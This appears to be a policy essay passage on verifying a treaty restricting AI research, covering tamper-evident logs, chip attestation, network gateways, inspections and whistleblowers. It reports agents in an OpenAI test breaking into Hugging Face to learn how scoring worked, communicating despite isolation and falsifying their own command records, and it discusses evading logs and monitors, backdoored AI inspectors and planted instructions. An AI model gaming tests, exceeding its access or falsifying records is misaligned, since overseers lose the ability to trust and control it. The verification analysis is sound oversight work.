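The design in *aiAuthZ* also lets the owner erase old content without breaking the chain, because the log's hashes cover a fingerprint of the content instead of the content. This would help developers that have promised to delete customers' data. But inspectors can't check erased content, so a treaty would have to set a minimum storage period.

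All of this uses existing technology. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces chained hashes back to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, already uses a related method across the internet.

### Why an unaltered log may be incomplete

An intact chain shows that nobody changed the entries after the inspectors received the hash, but not that the software recorded everything. If the software had never written entry 2, the remaining entries would form an equally valid chain.

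Inspectors cannot confirm compliance from an agent's log alone, however well the log is protected. Zhao proves this by comparing two hypothetical histories, one in which the agent did only what its log contains and another in which it also did something forbidden and left it out. The entries, signatures and hashes are identical in both, so no method that relies only on them can establish which history is true.

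*Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen software frameworks for running agents and found that in all of them, only the software running the agent writes the record of the agent's activity. Zhao cites a test from the same work in which a hash chain over that record detected none of 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28. Even the best reader in the study noticed only half of the alterations.

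Violations are easier to prove than compliance. One training run with no logged approval proves that a developer broke the rule, provided the log of approvals is complete. To confirm compliance, inspectors need evidence of every run from a source the developer doesn't control. Where a necessary record is missing, Zhao would call the result "undecidable" and report the loss separately as a record-keeping failure. That is fair to an honest company, but under a treaty it would give a cheater a reason to lose records. Drafters could make the loss of certain records a breach in itself.

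They would also need a stricter standard of independence. Zhao treats a mail server run by another team in the same firm as an independent source, which is reasonable for checking whether the team running an agent is honest. Under an agreement between states, the whole company may be cheating with its government's help, so the second record has to come from equipment that the other side can trust.

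### Attestation by the chips

The fullest record could come from the chips that run the agents. Baker and colleagues describe chips that contain a private key their owner can't read, and that start only with approved system software (secure boot). The software would record which code, data and model each chip used, then sign the record with the key, which is a form of attestation. An owner that can't replace the software may also be unable to delete a record or prevent the chip from making one.

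Some AI chips already have related features, which manufacturers call confidential computing. The UK's AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could defeat the current versions. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technologies in 2024. Researchers have also published attacks that require physical access to the machine. A chip's owner always has that access, so these attacks matter most when the owner is the suspected violator.

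Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory. In an example from Baker and colleagues, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, doubts that rival states would trust a commercial chip supplier to resist foreign governments, let alone its own. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore treats chip-based security as one layer of protection that needs other layers to back it up. That seems right for an agreement in the next few years.

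### Independent devices on the network

Inspectors could avoid relying on the AI chips by recording what passes through a data center's cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya et al.) describes a design for doing this.

1. All traffic between the data center and the outside world passes through a gateway device.
2. The device overwrites technical fields in each packet, such as port numbers, and removes patterns in the timing, because the owner could hide messages in either. The replacement values come from random numbers that both sides help to generate, so neither can choose them.
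3. The device hashes the content and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. An optical splitter on that cable gives the owner a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the owner can check that no secrets are leaving.
4. The owner stores the content, and inspectors later check a random sample against the hashes in a guarded facility, as they would when re-running outputs.

The system does not require both sides to trust any single processor. The designers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The records could take up substantial storage, because common services wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting. At the earlier site, which produced 3 trillion tokens a day, the formatting alone would take up about 600 terabytes a day before compression.

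The gateway makes it hard to send the results of hidden work out of the building but doesn't detect the work itself, which is a serious limitation for a research ban. A developer could run research agents, test their ideas and train a better model without any of the results leaving the site. Hidden instructions could also come in among customers' messages, which the gateway doesn't restrict. And a new training method may be short enough for an employee to remember. Cankaya would have guards or cameras monitor everyone who enters the building and the equipment they touch, but that wouldn't stop an employee from leaving with a memorized method.

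Taps on the cables between servers in the data center would show more. Cankaya wants enough evidence to identify every pass through a model, including when and on which hardware it ran. Cankaya considers the hardest violation to catch to be running a permitted model for a forbidden purpose, such as using an approved model for restricted research. But an experiment on eight chips may fit inside one server and send little over the cables between servers. Inspectors would then need taps inside the server, and Baker and colleagues say the strongest versions of these require redesigned hardware next to the chips.

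### Matching the records

Inspectors can check the log against a second source, such as the server's power meter. Each job in the log should show up on the meter, and each period of activity on the meter should match a job in the log. However, power readings can't show what an agent's work is for.

For agents, it is more useful to compare the agent's own log with the traffic between its software and the model. An agent needs the model to generate text before each step, so a recorder placed between the two captures every tool request, including those the log leaves out. *Hearsay* used this kind of record as its second source. However, the recorder would cover only models whose traffic passes through it, and a developer could still use an undeclared model on other chips.

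Some mismatches will have innocent causes, such as a memory error that changes a single bit. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as a violation. But if they dismissed every mismatch as a fault, cheating would be easy to excuse. The two sides would need to test the system in normal use to learn which errors are common, and agree in advance how much the owner must reveal at each stage of an investigation.

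### Committing to records before revealing them

States may be unwilling to hand over sensitive records at the start of negotiations. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes a solution to this problem for North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of nuclear sites, but North Korea feared that the list would serve as a target map if the talks failed.

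Under the proposal, North Korea would divide its map into a grid of 151,200 points and write a statement for each, saying what is there or that there is nothing. It would hash every statement, then hash the results in pairs, repeating until a single hash remained. Each statement would include a secret random number, so nobody could discover its content by hashing guesses. North Korea's diplomats could then bring the final hash to the first meeting on a piece of paper.

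This arrangement, known as a Merkle tree, lets the state reveal its statement about one site while keeping the others secret. The state hands over that statement and 18 hashes, from which anyone can recalculate the final hash. If the United States suspected a site, it could name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to show what it had declared there. A declared site could wait for its scheduled inspection, but an undeclared one would need a special inspection.

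A later report by UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, proposes similar commitments for missile silos, and *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes them for individual warheads.

AI developers could start making such commitments before any treaty exists. If a company deposited the hash of each model on the day it finished training, it could later prove the model's age under the nine-month rule. It could also commit to its training records and research plans every month and reveal them only if governments reached an agreement. Philippe and colleagues suggest including the previous commitment's hash in each new one, so that each one would also cover all the earlier ones.

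A commitment prevents the state from changing its declaration later, but doesn't ensure that the declaration is true. The escrow's test for omissions works only when the other side can name something suspicious. Satellites can supply the coordinates of a large building, but are unlikely to reveal eight chips in an ordinary office. Negotiators could partly address this by giving each tracked chip a place in the tree, so that inspectors who found a chip could ask what its owner had declared about it.

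### What outsiders reconstructed at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let two METR employees and a contractor investigate at its offices for six days in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much outsiders can learn from agents' records when a company cooperates.

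The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged through a software repository. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They could identify the agent that set up the main message board and follow another as it assigned work. They also concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

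Other facts were harder to recover. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They also searched the transcripts for the actions that had produced 100 randomly chosen messages, and estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Most transcripts lacked a small part, often because the agent's computing environment had been reset. The investigators never learned why many agents stopped at the same time.

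The agents had falsified some of their own recorded commands in over 7% of the transcripts. METR found no successful later edits to the transcripts or messages but couldn't rule them out. Hashes given to an outside party when the records were made would have shown whether anyone edited them later. They wouldn't have exposed the falsified commands, which were false from the start, or filled the gaps. The repository's messages were more useful for finding gaps because they formed a second record, though nobody had designed it for that purpose.

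OpenAI also controlled much of the investigation. It agreed on the questions with METR, but it set the dates, could remove non-public information from the report, and supplied the data, since METR couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly. The first set contained only about 285 transcripts, and OpenAI provided a much fuller one after METR pointed out the limitations. METR praised this openness, but inspectors from a rival state couldn't count on it. They would therefore need the right to choose records themselves from a list of hashes that the developer had submitted before any suspicion arose.

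### How ready the technology is

The software for tamper-evident logs is the most advanced part. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) cites a draft internet standard for agents' logs that includes chained hashes. It also notes that the EU's AI Act requires automatic event records for high-risk systems but doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering.

The devices that would let states trust each other's logs are much less developed. In August 2026 IFP reported that no AI verification technology was mature and that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide were working in the field. It proposed a consortium of government and industry to set goals, fund teams and give them access to hardware. Access is a major obstacle because one advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal prototyping cluster tens of millions.

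IFP also wants a contest in which teams receive small clusters, make mock agreements with each other, and win prizes for cheating undetected or catching another team. This would be valuable because most published methods have faced only attacks their designers thought of. Intelligence agencies would then try to defeat the devices in the verifiable data center that IFP recommends, which would also show whether the separate devices work together at an acceptable cost.

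These are proposals, but some companies have started building. Amodo says its pilot system for re-running outputs includes network taps, and that it is also working on hashing network packets and wiping memory. At Lucid Computing's test site, the attacking team controls the test plan, which makes Lucid's published results more credible. Cankaya thinks a usable system should take weeks or months to install and add less than 10% to the cost of the hardware, ideally under 1%. No one has yet shown that these targets can be met.

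A treaty would also need engineers on both sides who could build and examine the devices. Cankaya writes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that mainland China has essentially no research community working on AI verification for treaties. If governments want an agreement before the technology is ready, IFP expects they will need large-scale inspections or data center shutdowns, with intelligence agencies doing much of the checking.

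## On-site inspection of AI developers

Most of the devices that would let rival states trust each other's logs have not been built, but human inspectors can already visit a laboratory and read its records. They could follow an experiment from the first idea to the use of its results, which hardware sensors can't do. They would also see most of the developer's secrets, so much of the debate is about whether states would allow such inspections.

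### What inspectors would do

If developers have to register their research plans, inspectors can start by looking for the code, computing jobs and results that match each plan. A project registered as speech recognition should have speech recordings in its data and speech recognition tests in its results. Inspectors would also look for work that matches no plan.

In the machine rooms, inspectors would compare the chips in the racks with the owner's list, check the seals on the meters, and look for unlisted cables or servers.

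Reading the research takes much longer, and no team of people could read everything that tens of thousands of agents write. Scher's catalogue therefore includes AI-assisted code review, in which a model could read every change to the code and flag the few that don't fit a registered plan. It would raise false alarms for the same reasons as the content classifiers described earlier, but code is harder to disguise than conversation because the program still has to carry out the forbidden experiment when it runs.

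### From a flag to a finding

Suppose a company registers a project that will use 64 H100s for six days to train a model that reads X-rays. That is about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, just enough to need approval under the draft agreement, and the verification body approves it. When inspectors compare the month's plans with the job scheduler's log, they find that the job ran on 512 chips, and the power meter readings match the log.

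This could be innocent, since engineers often try several settings at once. The inspectors ask the company to preserve the code, data, saved weights and agents' transcripts. They check what they receive against the hashes the company deposited while the job was running.

The code shows that the job trained eight models instead of one. It tried four rules for adjusting the weights, each on two datasets. One dataset was X-rays, as planned, and the other was ordinary web text. The project leader says the text runs were a check on the software. The inspectors have part of the job re-run on guarded hardware, and the results match the saved weights, so the records seem genuine.

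The inspectors then look at what happened to the results. The agent that ran the job wrote a summary that ranked the four rules by how well they worked on text and said little about X-rays. A week later, an engineer copied the winning rule into the code the company uses to train its general models.

The inspectors can now report that the company exceeded its registration, because the log and the meters prove it. They can also report restricted research, because the company tested a general training method and then adopted it. If the company had not adopted the method, the second finding would have depended on whether the inspectors believed the project's leader.

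Inspectors caught this company because its job was large. A more careful company would have tested each rule on 8 chips, and inspectors who followed only the largest jobs would have missed it. Inspectors can partly solve this by also examining small jobs at random. The 5,000 research chips in the earlier example can run about 1,000 four-day experiments a week on 8 chips each. Eight inspectors who each spent a day per experiment could examine 40 of them a week. They would have only a 4% chance of examining any particular experiment, but an 87% chance of examining at least one from a project that needed 50. They would still have to recognize that the experiment belonged to a banned project, which is hard because a single small run on web text looks harmless.

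### Whole-lab inspection

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) contains the most ambitious proposal for on-site inspection. Choussat and Khoja, who work at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, want the United States and China to place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with broad physical access to offices and data centers. The inspectors could read the company's messages, work logs, code and chip telemetry, but could not change anything or operate the systems. Choussat and Khoja compare this to what a company's head of information security can see.

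The essay argues that an inspection regime needs no new technology. AI companies already log experiments and computing jobs, and according to the essay, most also record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data. Admitting inspectors might therefore require little more than giving them access to existing systems. Inspectors could have the company's own AI agents, or outside agents they trust, search these records for possible violations. They would check whether each of the jobs using the most computing power was capabilities research. They could also enforce limits on how long agents work alone, monitor how much computing goes to internal inference, and make sure that AI systems don't start training runs themselves.

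With this kind of access, inspectors could answer questions that other mechanisms can't. They could see whether the research agents were using the faster inference code. They could also read engineers' messages about why they ran an experiment, though engineers might eventually move those discussions elsewhere.

Choussat and Khoja suggest that detecting forbidden training runs or research may be "largely trivial" for people inside the company. That is plausible for large training runs, but too optimistic for small experiments. It would also be unwise to rely on the company's own AI agents, since a company that wanted to cheat could train them to overlook its violations. To find hidden projects, Choussat and Khoja rely on chip sales records, satellite images and electricity use, which also work best for large projects.

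### Would states give up the secrets?

IFP also expects that an agreement today would rely on intrusive inspections or shutdowns, but it wants to develop better tools first. It warns that without them, "pacing" AI development could become "a euphemism for pausing it", because governments could not restrict only the dangerous activities. The main disagreement is over whether a state would let its rival read its leading companies' code, and how much the rival would learn that it didn't already know.

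Choussat and Khoja think a rival country would learn little from inspecting AI developers that it couldn't learn in other ways. Researchers change employers, publish their work and discuss breakthroughs on company-wide message boards. Governments can bribe or coerce employees, break into networks, or hide spyware in hardware. A country that raced ahead would probably find its rival using stolen methods to keep up.

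IFP agrees that well-resourced state-backed groups can already steal model weights, but it wants to fix this with stronger security standards and more counterintelligence. It estimates that the United States leads China by about eight months, and it attributes that lead largely to having roughly ten times as much computing power. The lead therefore doesn't prove that the secrets are safe, since Chinese developers could know the methods but lack the chips.

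How companies treat their secrets is probably better evidence. According to METR, Anthropic said its redactions from METR's November assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that publishing the causes of its speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it also had commercial reasons for secrecy. But it evidently doesn't think all its competitors already know what caused the speed-up.

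A resident inspector can also learn more than a spy, who obtains only fragments, because the inspector can read about failed experiments and ask what the results mean. If the agreement collapsed, each side would leave with the other's best methods, and the side that had been ahead would lose more. Inspectors would also learn which systems were easiest to sabotage, which matters because Choussat and Khoja suggest sabotage, such as poisoned training data or attacks on chips, as a way to slow a country that refuses inspection.

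American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. The host could cover the warheads, so the counts revealed little about their design. Inspections of AI research would reveal more, because inspectors would have to read the developer's designs themselves.

Choussat and Khoja's best argument for whole-lab inspection is that states might value secrets less after a disaster. If AI caused mass unemployment or helped terrorists build weapons, governments might accept inspections they would reject today. Choussat and Khoja also present whole-lab inspection as a way to gain time to develop better verification tools. If a crisis comes before those tools are ready, something like their proposal may be the only alternative to switching data centers off.

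### Managed access at an AI developer

Managed access, which the Chemical Weapons Convention uses to protect secrets unrelated to the treaty, could limit how much AI developers have to reveal to inspectors. In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind panels and refused to let IAEA inspectors see them. Later that year, the two sides agreed that inspectors would check the pipes and connections around the machines instead. The agency could accept this because it needed to track the uranium and did not need to know how the centrifuges worked.

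An AI company could have inspectors read its code on its own computers in a guarded room, where they couldn't make copies. It could replace customers' names with numbers. Inspectors could choose projects at random, so that the company couldn't steer them towards compliant ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges a country that withholds full access to make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way. An AI company that refused to show a piece of code might, for example, have to run it on a guarded cluster.

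Companies are already negotiating similar terms with outside evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the measures under discussion include having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

Keeping the records on site also matters because attackers target evaluators too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for using public models in March, then probed its systems in May and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An inspectorate with copies of every leading company's research would attract much more capable attackers.

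The main problem with on-site inspection is that the secrets a company most wants to protect may be the evidence inspectors need. If inspectors can't see a model's architecture, they can't tell whether the company is researching a better one. At Brazil's Resende enrichment plant, inspectors could still track the uranium when the centrifuges were covered, but an AI developer has no equivalent material to track.

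### AI inspectors

An AI inspector might get around this problem, because it could read everything and then be made to forget it. IFP describes a trusted AI system that examines confidential material, gives the shortest useful answer, such as "the agreement was not breached", and then has its memory wiped. In practice, an inspection might go like this:

1. Both governments agree on the model and the questions, for example whether any job tested a general training method outside a registered plan.
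2. Their engineers load the model onto a machine with no outside connection and check the hash of its weights.
3. The company loads its code, experiment records and messages.
4. The model chooses from a few permitted answers, such as "no breach", "breach" and "cannot tell".
5. The engineers erase the machine, or destroy its storage while both sides watch.

If an AI model checked the company's files for breaches, both sides would have to trust it. Whoever trained the model could have taught it to answer "no breach" whenever it saw a certain phrase, and testing can't reliably rule this out. The company could also plant instructions or false statements in its files, such as a comment claiming that the verification body had already cleared a project.

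The inspecting state could use its own model, which it has more reason to trust. The short answer and the erasure would help prevent that model from leaking the company's secrets. But the inspecting state would have to bring a capable model into its rival's territory and guard the weights. The model could also falsely report a breach, so any report of a breach should identify the file responsible, which people from both sides could examine under managed access.

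The AI inspector also has access only to the records the company loads, so even an honest model will output "no breach" if the incriminating records are missing. As with agents' logs, someone has to check the files against deposited hashes and power-meter readings.

These checks depend on much of the monitoring hardware that Choussat and Khoja hoped to do without. For now, AI systems would be more useful as assistants to human inspectors, who can check the passages the systems flag.

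### Resident inspectors and the promises of 2026

Inspectors of AI developers need the kind of legal backing that resident inspectors at American nuclear plants have. Federal rules give the nuclear inspectors the same freedom of movement as regular employees, and plant operators may not warn staff that an inspector is coming. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant so that inspectors don't become too close to the people they oversee. Operators pay fees that cover much of the commission's budget, but they can't choose or dismiss the inspectors.

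AI companies have so far offered voluntary outside evaluation, which is weaker than inspection required by an international agreement. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. At the end of that month, executives of six companies, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary and one page long, and Reuters notes that it doesn't explain how the reviews should work.

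Some evaluators have since started work. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator and acknowledged that no standards yet existed for access or reporting. A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access and reports that only METR has the highest. OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November.

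| Developer and evaluator | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Faculty | Comparable to an employee's in principle; details unsettled in September | Anthropic can approve reports by new evaluators |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Review of the chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic and METR | Six people with company computers, office space and internal systems | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto a report |
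| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI can request redactions; employees' statements need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| OpenAI and METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Depends on the assessment | Each has a set focus |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises OpenAI's choice of organizations but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise because the evaluators don't get employee-level access. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord.

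Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But regulators appoint bank examiners, and Anthropic chose METR itself. Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluation work, and Accenture is also a business partner of Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argue against embedding firms that have other significant business with the company they assess.

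These evaluators also look for different things than a treaty inspector would. Apollo, for example, will study whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. An inspector enforcing a research ban could not accept METR's terms at Anthropic, because a developer could hide a violation in the excluded categories. The banned research may be about the architecture, and the developer may use customer accounts to disguise it.

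Still, this kind of access reveals things that outsiders would miss. METR's November assessment, separate from the embedded work, drew on staff interviews and about 11 weeks of internal data, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It identified three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

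METR could also compare what Anthropic said in public with what it said in private. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement made the company look further from a doubling than its own evidence suggested, though it wasn't false.

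Secrecy seems to hinder inspections of research speed more than inspections of other subjects. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the text notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But when METR examined how much AI was speeding up research, Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence, which is the kind needed to verify a treaty on automated research.

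### Could a foreign government rely on these auditors?

Domestic auditors can help a government check whether its own companies are obeying it. IFP thinks domestic enforcement may be possible without new technology, because companies fear legal penalties. It also wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to place staff inside leading developers, which would be closer to the nuclear model. But a foreign government also has to consider that the state itself may be cheating. The US could order an American auditor to keep quiet about a secret project, and a Chinese auditor would probably have even less freedom to report one.

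Foreign officials would also doubt the auditors' independence from the companies. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but it needs the companies to give it access. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Reuters reports that this concern influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. A rival government would discount their findings for that reason.

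Joint inspection would be more convincing than inspection by domestic auditors alone. Since the early 1990s, Argentina and Brazil have had a shared agency that sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian nuclear facilities and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. For AI, domestic auditors could do most of the reading, while foreign inspectors chose which jobs the auditors examined, watched them work and checked a random sample of their conclusions. The foreign inspectors would see far fewer secrets than if they inspected the whole lab. However, Argentina and Brazil had already begun to cooperate before they created their agency, and the United States and China would be starting from much less cooperation.

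The evaluators now inside AI companies could also help measure how much inspectors miss. Anthropic could secretly run a mock forbidden project for a month and see whether METR's six people noticed it. If they missed it despite employee-like access, foreign inspectors under managed access would probably miss it too.

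## Whistleblowers and interviews

Power meters and hashes can't show what a research project is for, but at least a few people usually know, because someone has to choose the experiments and act on the results. If the company in the X-ray example had not adopted the winning rule, inspectors would have needed someone who had heard the project leader plan the experiment.

Employees may also know about places that inspectors have never seen. Baker and colleagues list the people who would probably notice each kind of violation.

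| Violation | Who would probably know |
|---|---|
| A false description of declared work | Researchers on the project, the managers or officials who ordered it, and anyone who helped fool the monitoring equipment |
| Undeclared work in a known data center | The same people, and the staff who run the data center |
| A hidden data center | All of these, and builders, suppliers of chips and power, and staff in finance, purchasing and legal departments |

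The list is written for a large project. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to its first Gemini models. But an experiment on eight chips may need only one or two people. An electrician who wires a hidden data center may not know what it will be used for.

### How an international channel could work

An employee whose own government is cheating can't safely report to that government. She could report to the verification body instead, but some of its staff would come from her country and might pass on her name. Having officials from other countries receive the reports would be safer.

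A whistleblower also needs a safe way to reach the verification body. A state could watch her home and tamper with her computer, in which case encrypted messages wouldn't protect her. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building guarded by the verification body. Every visit would be the same length, so the company couldn't tell who had reported something. If 2,000 employees each made two half-hour visits a year, the visits would take 2,000 hours in total, about one interviewer's working year. Sending all of the chipmaker TSMC's roughly 100,000 employees would be impractical, but people who aren't closely watched could use ordinary anonymous internet tools.

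The company might leave important people off the list or send impostors. Inspectors could compare the list with published research and test whether the people it sends know what their jobs require.

An employee can also help without knowing about a violation. During her visit, she could read what the company had declared about her own work, on a screen that neither the company nor the inspectors could see. The engineer who set up the X-ray job might notice that the registered plan listed 64 chips and remember using 512. To protect trade secrets, Baker and colleagues would let employees describe a violation and say where to look, but not hand over models, data or code. The two sides would also agree on the questions inspectors could ask, and employees could tell the company if inspectors asked any others.

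Inspectors would compare a whistleblower's claim with the job logs and the deposited hashes. If they examined the job she reported immediately, the company might guess who had talked. They could instead wait a few weeks and include it in a batch of randomly chosen jobs. Checking a claim about a secret site would be harder to disguise, because inspectors would have to ask for access to that site.

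Some reports would be false. An employee with a grudge might make one up, or a rival's intelligence service might invent a story to get inspectors into a laboratory. Screening reports may also become more work. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that American whistleblower lawyers say AI is producing a surge of tips.

### Rewards and asylum

Scher suggests the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, as a model for rewards. A person whose original information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million receives 10% to 30% of the money collected. The SEC had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people by September 2024. It paid more than $60 million the following year, according to its *fy25 annual whistleblower report*, and more than $158 million the year after that, according to National Law Review's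 *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026), for a total of over $2.4 billion.

The latest awards went to 65 people and averaged about $2.4 million each, only a little more than one AI researcher has already risked. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it. He put nearly $2 million in equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), although the company backed down after press coverage. Rewards for exposing a treaty violation might therefore have to be much larger than the latest awards. Unless the verification body could fine states, it couldn't pay rewards out of fines, as the SEC does, and member governments would have to provide a fund. Baker and colleagues propose paying only for claims that inspectors have independently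 confirmed.

Money would probably do less to persuade employees of a secret state project, because their government can choose them for loyalty, forbid them to travel and threaten their families. A large reward is little use to someone who can't leave the country to spend it. Legal protection is also little use when the government granting it runs the project. Scher suggests guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would help those who could leave the country.

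### The arithmetic of secrecy

If each of n insiders independently has a probability p of reporting the project in a given year, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table uses a p of 0.5%, chosen only for illustration.

| People who know | Chance of a report within one year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5% | 39% |
| 200 | 63% | 99.3% |
| 2,000 | 99.996% | Practically 100% |

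The table suggests that large conspiracies are very unlikely to stay secret, a result that relies heavily on the assumption that each person's chance of talking is independent of everyone else's. But colleagues share the same security screening, the same beliefs about their country and the same fear of punishment. If the state jails one person for talking, the others all become less likely to talk.

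Suppose that half of all secret projects are so well controlled that nobody ever reports them, and that in the other half each insider has a 1% chance of reporting each year. The average chance per insider is still 0.5% a year. But the chance that a project is reported within a year is 43% if it has 200 insiders, and only 50% if it has 2,000. Adding insiders can't raise the chance above 50%, because nobody reports the well-controlled projects.

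The Soviet biological weapons program suggests that p can also be far below 0.5%. It ran for about 15 years under the treaty before Pasechnik's defection revealed it to Western governments. If only 1,000 of its tens of thousands of employees understood its purpose, that is one report in 15,000 person-years, or a yearly p of about 0.007%. At that rate, a project with 2,000 insiders would have about a 12% chance of exposure each year, and one with 200 would have just over 1%. One program is a poor basis for an estimate, and its employees had no safe channel for reporting, but it shows how optimistic the table could be.

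### When insiders talked, and when they didn't

Other insiders have exposed secret weapons programs. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave photographs of it to the *Sunday Times*. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, escaped to the United States with his family. The American government then pressed Taiwan to end its weapons program.

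Vil Mirzayanov's disclosure was less successful, and it shows that an insider's report is useful only if governments are willing to act on it. Mirzayanov was a Soviet chemist whose job included making sure that foreign spies couldn't detect traces of the chemical weapons program. In 1992 he publicly revealed the existence of the Novichok nerve agents. The Russian authorities arrested him but later dropped the case. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature a few months after his disclosure, but its lists still left out Novichoks at the time of the Salisbury poisoning 25 years later.

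Other programs stayed secret for years. South Africa had built six nuclear bombs by 1989. Foreign governments suspected a program, but South Africa confirmed it only in 1993, when President de Klerk announced that the country had already dismantled the bombs. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bomb, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and most of them didn't know its purpose. Some who did, such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. So a project can stay hidden from the public and some enemies while another rival learns a great deal about it.

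### What automation does to the number of insiders

Baker and colleagues expect automation to make evidence from staff less useful, because fewer people will be needed to develop AI. Suppose all 287 people listed as contributors to GPT-4 worked on a secret project, and each independently had a 0.5% chance of reporting it within a year. The chance of at least one report that year would be 76%. If AI systems replaced nine-tenths of them, 29 people would remain and the chance would be about 14%. With five people, it would be 2.5%. A state could also choose five people much more carefully than 287.

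Some people would probably still be involved, since someone has to order the project and people build and maintain data centers. But many of these people wouldn't know what the chips were doing, and a small project could use an existing building.

Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of AI whistleblowers. A treaty could require developers to train automated researchers to refuse to help with violations and try to report them. A cheating state could remove this training, but the people who removed it would know about the violation and could report it. The requirement might make cheating a little riskier, but a few trusted engineers could probably remove the training.

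### Making reporting a duty

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project in 1944 and later shared the Nobel Peace Prize, wanted treaties to rely on citizens as well as inspectors. He proposed a system he called citizens' reporting, in which each member of a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons would pass a law giving its citizens the right and the duty to report violations to an international authority.

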